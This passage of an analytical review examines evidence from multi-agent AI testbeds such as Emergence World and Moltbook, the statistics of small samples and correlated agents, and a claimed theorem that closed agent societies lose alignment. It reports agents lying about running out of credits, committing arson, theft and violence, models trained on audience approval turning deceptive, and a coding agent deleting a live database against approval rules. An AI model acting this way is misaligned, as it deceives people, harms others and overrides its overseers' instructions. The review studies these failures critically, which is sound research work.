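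| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, with real disagreement | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None; all dead after about four days | 183 | A few proposals before the collapse | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | None; all dead within seven days | 2 | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | The most active town, with opinion closely divided | 15 |

The Claude agents passed a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, but 98% of votes were in favour, so proposals got little scrutiny at the town hall. The Gemini agents all survived, but crime rose until the end, and they maintained elaborate shared stories that did not match the recorded state of their world. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours, the victim hit back, and theft and threats soon followed. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, so their town would have looked safe by its crime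 count alone, but they failed to do what they needed to stay alive.

The Claude town was less honest than its crime record suggests. A language model flagged possible deception in every town except the GPT-5-mini one, and the researchers checked the flagged messages against the record of payments and events. They confirmed 18 deceptive messages in the Claude town, more than in any other. Typically, an agent that still had credits told others that it had none left and would shut down. But the 18 messages came from only a few episodes, because the same lie told to five neighbours counted as five messages. The Claude town also had more opportunity for deception, since it had ten living agents for the full 15 days, while the Grok town lasted only four days.

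#### The same models in the mixed town

The mixed town provides the study's most direct evidence on whether an agent's behavior depends on the agents around it. The share of Grok's actions that broke the rules fell from 4.6% in its own town to 0.4% in the mixed town. Gemini's share fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, GPT-5-mini's hardly changed (0.4% to 0.5%), and Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%.

Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. Emergence AI goes further and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence for this in Claude is three actions by one agent. Kade, a Claude agent, threatened a Gemini agent called Flora and then stole from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. The other Claude agent broke no rules. Kade may have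 learned a new norm, but it may equally have had a tendency to retaliate all along, which would not have shown in a town without crime. A researcher could check this by pairing a single Claude agent with a scripted arsonist.

The drop in Grok's rate is larger but also hard to interpret, because the mixed town changed Grok's roles as well as its neighbours. Grok played all ten roles in its own town but only three in the mixed one. The first clashes in the Grok town involved the intelligence specialist (which threw the first punch), the conflict mediator and the resource strategist. In the mixed town, Grok still played the intelligence specialist, but Gemini played the other two. Roles clearly mattered, since two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper counts in the mixed town, and the third committed only three. A fair comparison would keep the same model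 in the same role and change only its neighbours.

The paper suggests that crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because the agents developed some restraint, but this explanation has a similar problem. According to Emergence AI, seven of the agents had died by the time crime levelled off, including Mira, the second-worst offender, which had cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

#### What limits the evidence

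The paper reports one run per town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration several times and the general pattern held, but they do not give the number of runs or the results of the others. One early fight can affect all ten agents in a town, so they are not independent trials. Some of the published figures also conflict. The company's post lists 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent lists 237, and the paper gives the number of fires Flora set as 28 in one part and 56 in another.

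The researchers also chose the label for each town's outcome. By their own criteria, a town has collapsed if fewer than half of its starting agents are still active before the end. The GPT-5-mini town and the mixed town would both qualify, but they call these outcomes "dysfunction" and "complexity" and use "collapse" only for Grok.

The agents' instructions encouraged some of the bad behavior. Every agent was told that it could gain influence if it would "assert social dominance through physical interactions" such as punching, and was then reminded that violence was a crime. The conflict mediator's role was to create conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary. An agent that threw a punch might have been following its instructions, so the crime counts partly measure how each model resolved contradictory instructions. The models were also the companies' cheaper versions, not their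 best.

The study has no single-agent baseline. Nobody placed one Gemini agent in the town with scripted neighbours to see whether it would still start fires. The high crime rate in the Gemini town could therefore be a collective failure or a trait of the model that an ordinary single-agent test would have found.

Everyone who wrote the paper works for Emergence AI, which develops software for running groups of agents. The company ends its post by inviting collaborations and arguing that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of autonomous AI. It therefore has a commercial interest in the view that tests of individual models are not enough. But it has released the prompts and the logs of the representative runs, so outsiders can check the counts, although one log per town doesn't show how much the results varied between runs.

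### When the group becomes the training data

In all these experiments, the base models stayed the same and only the agents' memories and circumstances changed. But a developer who trains models on what happens in a group can make the group's influence permanent.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied language models competing for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, and were then trained on the versions that won. The trained models did better with the audiences but became less honest, even though they had instructions to stay truthful. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

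The increases are relative, so the largest one may start from a low base. The audiences were language models playing people. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of competition from that of seeking approval, since a model trained to please an audience without any rival might drift in the same direction. Still, the experiment shows how a harmless-looking measure of success can reward a model for ignoring its instructions. Moltbook's votes don't directly train the agents' base models, but a developer who used the most popular posts as training data would create a similar pressure.

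In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that a society of agents cannot keep improving itself, stay completely isolated and remain safe all at once. If they are right, any closed population that trains on its own output must eventually lose its alignment, however good its members were at the start.

Their model works in rounds. The agents produce texts, a selection rule that depends only on the agents' current state keeps some of them, and every agent then trains on the result. Wang and colleagues represent human standards of safety as a probability distribution over texts, π*, which gives most of its weight to safe ones. The state of all the agents after round *t* is Θₜ. Isolation means that the next state depends on the current one and on chance, but receives no new information about π*. A standard theorem of information theory, the data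 processing inequality, then gives

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I stands for mutual information, or how much one could learn about human standards by examining the agents. Copying a photograph of a document works in the same way, since no copy can contain more of the original than the photograph did.

This proves that the information can't increase. Wang and colleagues write that it inevitably degrades, but the inequality also allows it to stay the same. For example, a closed group could practise mathematics and use a frozen copy of its original safety rules to discard unsafe training examples. The agents would get better at mathematics, and the information in the rules would stay intact. This arrangement is possible in an isolated group, but the paper's model leaves it out because every agent in the model retrains in every round.

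The inequality limits what the agents can know about π*, but drawing conclusions from it about what they do requires a further argument. An agent could know exactly what people consider safe and ignore it, or forget most of the reasons behind a rule and still follow it.

Wang and colleagues try to make that argument from the limited size of each training set. Behaviour that does not appear in the sample gets no support in the next round of training. Suppose one text in 10,000 shows an agent refusing a rare but dangerous request, and each round uses 10,000 texts. The chance that a round contains no such refusal is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. Over many rounds, the agents could easily lose the habit. Safety could plausibly decay this way, but sampling drops rare unsafe behaviour just as readily. Whether the group becomes more or less safe depends on which kind of behaviour is rarer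 and on what the selection rule favours.

Despite the paper's title, Moltbook can't test the theorem, because it is not isolated and its agents' base models do not retrain on one another's posts. Wang and colleagues describe false beliefs that spread by agreement, agents that gradually talk each other out of their safeguards, and conversations that end in repetition. These may well happen on an open network, but the isolation in the proof can't be their cause there. The paper also reports a decline in safety in small closed systems, which fits the theory better. Such an experiment can show that safety decays under a particular training rule, but not that it decays under every rule.

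The inequality matters in practice for a closed population that trains on its own output. Once such a group has lost information about what people want, it cannot reliably recover that information from its own conversations. The experimenter therefore has to keep comparing the agents with outside human judgements and feed in corrections when they drift.

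## What control an experimenter has in each kind of testbed

An experimenter can correct a population only if they control it, and testbeds differ greatly in how much control they allow. In a two-player game on a laptop, the experimenter sets everything except the models' answers. On Moltbook, a visiting researcher controls only the agents they bring.

The table compares four kinds of testbed. Small games have fixed payoffs and few possible moves, like the game in which pairs of agents earned a reward for picking the same name. Closed simulated worlds, such as Emergence World, add tools, memories and many kinds of action, and the experimenter runs the environment. Open networks admit agents from strangers. Fleets are groups of agents that a company uses for its own business, such as a few hundred coding or customer-service agents.

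| Testbed | Who chooses the participants | Can a technique be assigned at random? | Can the run be reset and repeated? | What counts as the outcome | Closeness to real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small game | The experimenter | Yes, by agent or by group | Yes, often thousands of times | Payoffs, or how often agents cooperate | Low: few moves and simple rules |
| Closed simulated world | The experimenter | Yes, best by whole run | Yes, but one run may take days | Survival, rule-breaking or shared resources, from the software's own records | Middling: long tasks and tools, but invented stakes |
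| Open network | Anyone who registers an agent | Site rules only by the operator; outsiders can vary only their own agents | No | Posts, comments, votes and spam | High for similar sites, with real owners and real scams |
| Fleet at work | The company, while its customers choose the tasks | Yes, by team, customer or task, if the company agrees | No, since a payment or deletion may be final | Finished tasks, incidents, complaints and staff interventions | Highest, for the same kind of work |

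GovSim's fishery falls between a small game and a simulated world, because its catches follow fixed arithmetic but its agents talk freely.

In a closed world, the experimenter may also set the agents' motives. *Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu, 2025) describes a simulated social network whose agents start as strangers. In each round, an agent can post, comment, send a private message or do nothing, and then the agents vote on what they have read. Each agent has a motive, and a formula scores how well the agent fulfils it. For example, an agent whose motive is to present itself well gets a higher score for posting often and for getting more likes than dislikes. A "coach" can also give the agents tips, and an experimenter could switch it on in a random half of the runs to measure its effect.

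But Schneider and colleagues added the scores because agents without them tended to act in purely greedy ways. If the agents then chase approval, they do so partly because the researchers built that motive into the formula. A safety technique tested in such a world may therefore work only against the motives the experimenter thought to write down.

When a fleet of agents does real work, the incentives and consequences are real, which makes trials both more informative and more dangerous. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a live database with the records of more than a thousand users. The agent did this during a freeze on changes, despite instructions to get human approval. A company could test a safeguard by requiring a second agent to approve every deletion in a random half of its teams. But it could not restart the trial from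 the same point after a disaster, and disasters may be so rare that neither half has one.

Qi and colleagues argue that a test score predicts behaviour in use only if the test has a mix of situations similar to that in use, and that tests often leave out rare, severe situations. They focus mainly on single agents, but the point also applies to fleets. A year of records from customer-service agents covers the situations those agents meet, but may be a poor guide to how agents that trade shares behave.

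### Watching an open network

Moltbook has verified the human owners of only about 7% of its registered agents. Suppose a researcher finds that these agents post less spam than the others. Verification may make owners more careful, or careful owners may be more likely to verify. The site may also have banned many spammers before their owners could be verified. Any of the three could produce the same figures, but only the first implies that compulsory verification would reduce spam. More data of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the difference but wouldn't show what caused it.

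Studies of influence between agents have a similar problem. If an angry post gets angry replies, the anger may have spread, but the topic may also make most models write angrily, or agents with hostile personality files may seek out angry posts. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), which uses Moltbook data, warns that links between posts and replies show an association in conversation, not a cause. It recommends adding controlled simulations that vary the agents' prompts, base models, memory and rules of interaction.

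In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put thirteen of their own OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and woke each one every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions per agent. One agent had the default set-up. Four had different personality files, four had different base models, and four had different rules about memory and checking their actions before taking them.

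The personality files had a large effect on how much the agents wrote. An agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, an agent told to explain things averaged 261, and the default agent averaged 92. Averages for the four agents with different base models ranged from 96 to 216 words. The gap between 9 and 261 is unlikely to be chance, so an owner's instructions can shape an agent's style on a busy public site.

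The smaller differences are much less certain, because each set-up had only one agent. For instance, Wilson and colleagues compared two agents that had to check every action. The one whose memory was wiped after each session took part in 11 communities, while the one that kept its memory took part in 4. They suggest that an agent without memory forms no habits. But a second copy of each agent might have shown the opposite, and 400 sessions with the same agent can't rule this out.

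The wake-up message also differed between groups. It told the default agent to follow its personality file, the agents with other base models to engage with the platform, and the agents with other rules to follow their rules file. Any difference between the default agent and either of the other groups could therefore come from the message as well as from the changed model or rules. Rate limits silenced some sessions, and the researchers restarted others by hand. The study shows that outsiders can run an experiment on Moltbook, but it measured style and choice of community rather than safety, so it doesn't test an alignment technique.

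### What a randomised trial there would need

Meta, as Moltbook's owner, could run a randomized trial of the posting limit. It would have to randomize by owner, lifting the limit for all of an owner's agents or none of them. If it instead lifted the limit for a random half of accounts, an owner with 88 agents would have about 44 unrestricted ones and could do all the advertising through those. Randomizing by owner is hard because Meta has verified so few owners.

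Even if Meta assigns the limit by owner, restricted and unrestricted agents can still read one another's posts. If restricted agents copy the habits of unrestricted ones, the trial will underestimate the limit's effect. Assigning the limit by community, or submolt, can lead to an overestimate instead. Suppose two groups of submolts each get 1,000 advertisements a day, and Meta applies the limit to one group. If spammers respond by moving 300 advertisements to the other group, the counts become 700 and 1,300. Comparing the two groups would then suggest that the limit cut spam by 46%, although the site still gets 2,000 advertisements a day.

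A cleaner design would divide the owners at random among, say, 40 separate copies of the site and apply the limit in 20 of them. Agents in one copy could not see or post in another, and moderators would treat all the copies alike apart from the limit. Meta would define spam beforehand, include deleted posts and banned accounts when measuring it, and run the trial long enough for spammers to look for ways around the limit. It would also have to keep owners from registering new agents in other copies.

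An outside researcher can't change the site's rules but can randomise what their own agents do. For example, they could have their agents post a warning under a random half of new posts that ask for secret keys, then count how many agents hand over a key in each half. This is a fair test of the warning as long as few agents read posts from both halves.

Votes would be a poor outcome measure for such a trial. Research cited by Li and colleagues found that the top 10% of Moltbook posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. A few very popular posts assigned by chance to one half could determine that half's average, so it's better to use an outcome that counts at most once per post, such as whether any agent gave away a key.

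### Why many agents may be few observations

A statistical formula shows how much less we can learn from a trial when its agents tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose *N* agents each produce a result, such as the number of rules they break, and every pair of results has the same correlation ρ. A ρ of 0 means one agent's result doesn't help predict another's, while a ρ of 1 means the results always match.

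The average of *N* independent results has a variance of σ²/*N*, where σ² is the variance of a single result. With correlated results, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ. Dividing *N* by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent agents that would give an equally precise average:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) = 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, so it would still be about 10 for a million agents with the same correlation. Reducing ρ to 0.01 would raise the effective sample size of the original 1,000 agents to about 91.

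If 1,000 independent agents all behave well, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If the agents' behavior is so correlated that they provide only as much evidence as 10 independent agents, the rate could be as high as 26%. An experimenter can't tell from the trial which figure is right, because correlation can't be estimated when every result is the same.

A shared base model raises ρ because the agents share its blind spots. Giving them different personalities may not lower it much. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) cites concerns that agents built on language models lack behavioural diversity, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a finding that they drift towards an "average persona". Correlation also depends on what the researcher measures. The thirteen agents in the Moltbook experiment wrote at very different lengths, but the nine that ran on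 Gemini 2.5 Flash might all have fallen for the same malicious link.

How much it matters that agents share a model depends on the claim being tested. If a researcher wants to know how often Gemini 2.5 Flash agents leak keys, a weakness common to all of them is part of what the researcher is measuring. If the claim is about AI agents in general, a thousand copies of one model are close to a single observation, so the researcher needs to test more models. In either case, the behavior of agents that talk to each other becomes correlated, because one bad idea can spread through the whole group.

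When an outcome is measured for the whole group, such as whether a fishery collapses, each run counts as one observation, no matter how many agents take part. The published runs of Emergence World included 50 agents in total, so they provide five observations of such outcomes, one per type of town.

Suppose half of all untreated groups collapse, and a technique would cut that to a quarter. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 58 runs with the technique and 58 without it. At 15 days each, those 116 runs would take nearly five years if done one after another, so the experimenter would have to do many of them in parallel.

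The cost of a run depends mainly on how much the agents read. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) prices a run in which 100 agents each act ten times at each of 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the model. With only 100 tokens (word fragments) in and 100 out per call, a run would have cost about $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, and 116 runs about $580. An agent that reads a forum before replying might need 10,000 tokens per call, which would raise the total for 116 runs to about $12,000. More capable models cost far more, so experimenters have a strong reason to use cheap ones, even though the tests are supposed to inform decisions about the most capable models.

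### Grading evidence by its weakest link

A trial can have enough runs and a fair comparison but still provide little evidence about real use. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a way to limit what people claim from such trials. It defines a sandbox as a controlled environment with instruments that record what happens and ways for people to step in. It lists fifteen properties of the evidence a sandbox can produce, including whether others can repeat the run, whether the records capture the cause of a failure, and whether anyone has compared the results with real use.

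Each property gets a grade of absent, weak, moderate or strong, relative to a particular claim. The evaluator picks out the properties whose failure would by itself defeat the claim, and the claim can then be no stronger than the lowest grade among them:

L(D) = min e(d), over every necessary property d

Here *D* is the claim about real use, e(d) is the grade for property *d*, and L(D) is the highest grade the claim can have.

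One of their four examples concerns agents tested in WebArena, which provides working websites on the tester's own servers, and ToolSandbox, which provides imitation software tools. Suppose the agents complete most of their tasks, and someone concludes that they are safe to use with real accounts. Observation and repeatability can both be strong if the records are complete and the software versions are fixed. But the conclusion also requires evidence that permission checks would limit what an agent can do with a real account. If the test has produced no such evidence, it does not support the conclusion. The same records can support the narrower claim that the agents complete most of these tasks with these tools.

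The same method applies to Moltbook's posting limit. A simulated forum could record every post and repeat the trial hundreds of times. Its spammers might still represent real ones poorly, because they can't buy accounts or earn money, and perhaps nobody has compared the simulation with Moltbook. Support for the claim that the limit would reduce spam on Moltbook would then be absent, and more runs would not change that. This is why Singh and colleagues treat repeatability and transfer separately. To raise the grade, someone would have to check the simulation against the site.

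The rule prevents the common mistake of letting impressive results on one property distract from another that is missing. It is a cruder guide to how much to believe a claim, because it gives no probability that a system is safe and grades a claim with one weak property the same as a claim with five. The grades in the examples are the researchers' own judgements, and other evaluators might disagree about which properties a claim needs. Singh and colleagues say that nobody may drop a property just because its grade is inconvenient, but someone still has to enforce this.

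### Validating a simulated society

A closed simulation can be perfectly repeatable and still misrepresent its subject. Larooij and Törnberg argue that this is the central difficulty for simulations of people that use language models. Social scientists have simulated societies since the 1970s, usually with agents that followed a few simple rules, but critics found the agents unrealistic and the models hard to check against data. Language models make the agents far more lifelike, but Larooij and Törnberg think they may also make the simulations harder to check. Nobody can readily explain why a language model gave a particular answer, the same input can produce different answers, and the model may misrepresent the group it is meant to simulate.

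The model's training data may also include the research that the simulation is meant to reproduce. If simulated users form echo chambers, they may have done so because of how they interacted, or because the training data contained many papers about echo chambers.

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how 35 studies checked their simulations. Fifteen relied only on subjective judgements, such as whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable, and 22 used such judgements as their main check. Some used one language model to judge another's output, which is circular if the two share faults. Even the studies that used real data often checked the wrong thing, for instance by comparing writing style when the simulation was about how information spreads. The pattern is clear, though the exact counts could shift a little because one person did all the coding.

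One proposal sets three minimum requirements for checking a simulation. The check should concern the mechanism or outcome that the simulation is about, and it should use data from people or experiments planned in advance. The result should also hold over several runs and, where possible, when important settings change.

The review left out studies that did not aim to model human behaviour, and part of its critique does not apply when AI agents are the subject. One of the reviewed studies simulated Reddit and found that early likes and dislikes swayed the agents more than they sway people. This difference makes the simulation inaccurate as a model of Reddit, but it is a useful finding about how AI agents respond to one another's votes.

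A researcher studying AI agents still has to show that the agents in the test resemble the ones the claim is about. Ten copies of a cheap model in an invented town may behave quite differently from ten assistants with access to their owners' files, just as they may from ten people. The researcher also still has to check the right mechanism, repeat the run, and use outside data, but the data should come from deployed agents instead of people. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes how the platform AgentSociety compares its simulated people with large social surveys. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to those surveys would be activity logs from open networks and working fleets.

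A model's training data can mislead experimenters in this setting too. If an agent cooperates because it recognises a textbook game, the experimenter has correctly observed how it behaves in that game, but has only weak evidence of how it would behave in a business deal with the same payoffs and no familiar name. The experimenter can check for this by disguising the game in several unfamiliar stories and comparing the results.

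The critique applies in full wherever a test of AI agents includes simulated people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, for example, the rise in deceptive marketing was a real change in the trained models, but the customers were simulated. Finding out whether real customers would have rewarded the same deception requires data from people.

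## Whether behaviour on an open network comes from the agents

Activity logs from Moltbook can help researchers check a simulation of AI agents only if the agents produced the activity themselves. If their owners typed the posts, the logs are data about people. To study collective failures there, researchers also need agents that affect one another, because thousands of agents that ignore each other would reveal little more than a test of one agent.

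### Telling agents from owners by their timing

An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who prompts an agent does so at odd moments. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li built a test on this difference. For each account, the test takes the gaps between consecutive posts and divides their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

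CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

Suppose two accounts each publish five posts in 16 hours. One leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, with a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.71 hours, so its CoV is about 0.18. The other leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Its mean is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is about 5.2 hours, so its CoV is about 1.3. Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting, one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and anything in between as mixed.

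Among accounts with at least five posts in the site's first two weeks, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. For each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, Li then searched for the earliest post or comment with certain keywords, checked the timing of the account behind it, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown in early February. Li reasoned that a theme that depended on owners' efforts should become less common once owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

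| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a human |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by a human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably started by a human |
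| "My human" as a name for the owner | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site's instruction file |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

None of the themes came from a clearly autonomous account, and Li concluded that humans had overwhelmingly driven these stories.

### What the timing test can miss

Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts in the data had enough posts to classify. Li counts 5,387 of these as human-influenced, which is a majority of the classified accounts but less than 10% of all accounts.

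An agent can also post at irregular times without human involvement, since it need not post every time its heartbeat wakes it. If it posts on a random share *p* of its visits, the CoV of its gaps is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half of its visits would have a CoV of about 0.71 and count as mixed. It would count as autonomous only if it posted on more than three-quarters of its visits.

The shutdown distorts the measure more. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, with 20 gaps between posts in the data and one of them the 44-hour shutdown, would have a CoV of about 1.45. Under Li's threshold, it would count as human-influenced. Li describes discarding gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. In the three days after the restart, when the shutdown could no longer affect the gaps, 47.9% of the classified accounts counted as autonomous, and a few days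 later 39.3% did. Li attributes part of the difference between these figures and 15.3% to irregularity that appears only over longer periods, which may also be a factor.

Accounts can also be wrongly classed as autonomous. Regular timing is evidence that a timer triggered the posts, but an owner can put finished text on a timer, as Li acknowledges. Exame found accounts posting roughly every three minutes, and likewise treats their regularity as proof of automation but not of autonomy. The accounts that Li classed as autonomous published a median of 11.3 posts a day, or about one every two hours. The site's instructions at the time had agents check in no more than once every four hours, so many of these accounts can't have been following the standard heartbeat.

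Li looked for support for the timing test in other signs of human control, such as advertising, remarks about completing an assigned task, and features of the owner's X account. None of these was associated with irregular timing. Li takes this to mean that timing and content reflect separate kinds of human involvement. That is possible, since an owner can tell an agent to post advertisements on a schedule, but the timing test still has no independent support.

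The paper's main check is therefore the shutdown. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li argues that human-operated accounts came back first. But no agent could return until a human had reconnected it, so a quick return shows only that the owner was paying attention at the time. The owner may have left the agent alone afterwards. Li also contradicts this argument elsewhere, attributing the high share of autonomous accounts after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before owners did.

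A different timing test gives a much lower figure. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) flags an agent as possibly human-controlled if it shows at least three of four signs: little posting at night by US Eastern time, a silence of more than 12 hours, unusually uneven hourly activity, and posts almost entirely at weekends. It flagged 942 agents, or 8.8%. Much of the gap between 8.8% and 54.8% comes from the stricter rule. An agent controlled by an owner in East Asia could also not show the first sign, because the owner is awake during the American night.

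In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. They see this as indirect evidence that owners run most agents interactively. The pattern fits that explanation, but an agent on a laptop that its owner closes every night would show the same daily cycle.

None of these methods has passed a test on accounts whose controller was known. Li recommends such a test, and it would not be hard to run. Wilson and colleagues, for instance, had thirteen agents on Moltbook that they woke on a fixed timer. A CoV above 1 for those agents would cast serious doubt on the method that relies on it.

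### What the viral posts can show

The origins of the six themes are weaker evidence than they seem. Li could classify the first account for only four of them, and none of those four was autonomous. If 15.3% of accounts were autonomous and each account had the same chance of starting a theme, the probability of this result would be 0.847^4, or about 51%. It would therefore be unsurprising even if autonomous accounts were just as likely as others to start a trend.

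The fall after the shutdown is also ambiguous. Use of "my human" fell almost fourfold, but Li attributes that phrase to the site's instruction file, so a steep fall need not mean that owners stopped prompting their agents. The keywords were also broad. The earliest "consciousness" post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and knowing who wrote it wouldn't explain all 14,783 posts and comments that matched the search.

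There is better evidence, independent of posting rhythm, that humans were behind some of the famous examples. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of MIRI traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed on the site. Li also notes that anyone with an agent's key could post in its name without using a language model.

It may be impossible to tell whether a single post originated with the agent or its owner. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that an owner could privately instruct an agent to write anything it might have written unprompted, on the same topic, in the same style and at the same time. Outsiders can't see such instructions, so a screenshot of an agent plotting against its owner isn't enough to show that the agent came up with the plot. Researchers might still learn from average differences between groups of agents that owners directly control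 one kind of account more often than another.

### Owners who steer without writing the posts

Dividing posts into autonomous and human-prompted leaves out much of what owners do. *When Agents Talk* (2026) suggests that some owners' configuration files direct an agent precisely, while others leave it a lot of freedom. If an owner's file tells an agent to spread spam, the agent's posts are autonomous in the sense that nobody prompted each one, but the harm began with the owner. The same paper reports that some humans got around the site's agent verification to run spam campaigns.

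For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 agent owners in July and August and surveyed 53. One owner had set his agent to write about affordable food and widened its subject to finance when its replies became repetitive. Another used his agent for promotion and "didn't really care too much about what it was saying" as long as it earned votes and nobody flagged it as spam. In the survey, 94% had changed their agent's set-up, and about two thirds did so at least once a week.

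An agent like this can post on a regular timer while its owner keeps redirecting it. A timing test would classify it as autonomous, which is true in a narrow sense, but a change in its behaviour over a month might come entirely from the owner. The survey probably overstates how much the average owner intervenes, because Lai and colleagues invited only owners of unusually distinctive agents, and fewer than one in five of those they contacted gave a usable answer. The researchers also could not check whether owners drafted or edited posts, because Moltbook keeps no record of this.

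### How many agents there are

Estimates of Moltbook's population differ by several orders of magnitude, depending on what one counts.

| What is counted | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 2.92 million | 1 October 2026 | Exame |
| Agents with a verified human owner | 214,000 | 1 October 2026 | Exame |
| Accounts that had posted or commented | 181,585 | 27 January to 15 June | Lai and colleagues |
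| Of these, accounts with a regular schedule and at least ten posts or comments | 30,076 | 27 January to 15 June | Lai and colleagues |
| Accounts that wrote 52% of sampled posts | 10 | June to September | Exame |

The site had about 17,000 owners when it claimed 1.5 million agents. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate text, in 13.7% of the agents in their data. The largest operation published the same token-minting message 2,411 times under 136 names. Li found that 31% of early agents shared a base name with at least two others, although agents that share a name such as "Gpt" may have different owners.

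Posting was already concentrated in a few busy accounts, and the concentration has grown. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one author with 6,384 posts in 15 days, about 426 a day. In Exame's count, a single account, which presents itself as a student of how agents fail, wrote 1,251 of the 12,225 posts sampled from June to September. For an experimenter, half of the site's recent posts are therefore observations of at most ten agents, however many are registered.

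Exame also found 651 comments that contained what looked like leaked instructions or drafts, some beginning with a note that the user wanted a short, genuine comment. These show that a language model wrote the text, but not who wrote the instructions.

### Whether votes change the agents

Two large studies of Moltbook seem to disagree about whether agents respond to approval. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that upvotes make them post more and drift from their declared personalities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) concluded that agents ignore feedback.

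Feng and colleagues calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% among the most popular agents and about 35% among agents with little karma (the total score an account has earned from votes). The researchers interpret the pattern as a response to reward.

There was no control group, and chance alone would produce part of this pattern. If the most upvoted of an agent's *n* posts is equally likely to be at any position, the expected share of posts after it is (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). That is 25% for an agent with two posts, 33% for three and 45% for ten. A share of 35% is normal for agents with three or four posts, whether or not they notice votes. Chance does not explain the 60%, but reward is only one possible explanation. If popular accounts got their best scores in the site's viral first days, most of their posts would have come later regardless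 of reward.

The claim about personality has a similar weakness. For 71% of 9,214 agents, posts after the most upvoted one resembled the agent's self-description less than earlier posts had. But Feng and colleagues also found that agents' posts moved away from their self-descriptions simply as days passed. In February, many agents also began posting short blocks of code to claim a Moltbook token called mbc-20, and on 9 February such blocks made up 96% of the day's posts. An agent that joined in would suddenly have sounded nothing like its self-description, however many upvotes it had received.

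The study by Li and colleagues has a better control. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and asked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the successful ones. Their measure is

Net Progress = change in distance from the low-scoring posts − change in distance from the high-scoring posts

where distance means difference in meaning, as estimated by a language model. Suppose an agent's first ten posts lie at an average distance of 0.20 from both groups. If the next ten lie 0.15 from the high-scoring group and 0.25 from the low-scoring one, Net Progress is 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10, and the agent seems to be learning what others like. The researchers then shuffled the scores at random among the same posts and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were both centred close to zero and almost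 completely overlapped. The same happened when they compared phrasing instead of meaning.

These findings are compatible. An agent could post twice as often after a success and drift from its self-description without moving closer to what earned the votes, in which case its Net Progress would be zero. The two teams disagree about the cause, and on this the shuffled scores favour Li and colleagues. But their result applies only to agents with at least 20 posts, groups of three posts are noisy, and a small average effect could be hard to detect between two broad, overlapping distributions. It also doesn't address how often agents post. An outside researcher could test whether upvotes affect that by having their own agents upvote a random half of new posts, then comparing how much the agents behind each half posted over the next week.

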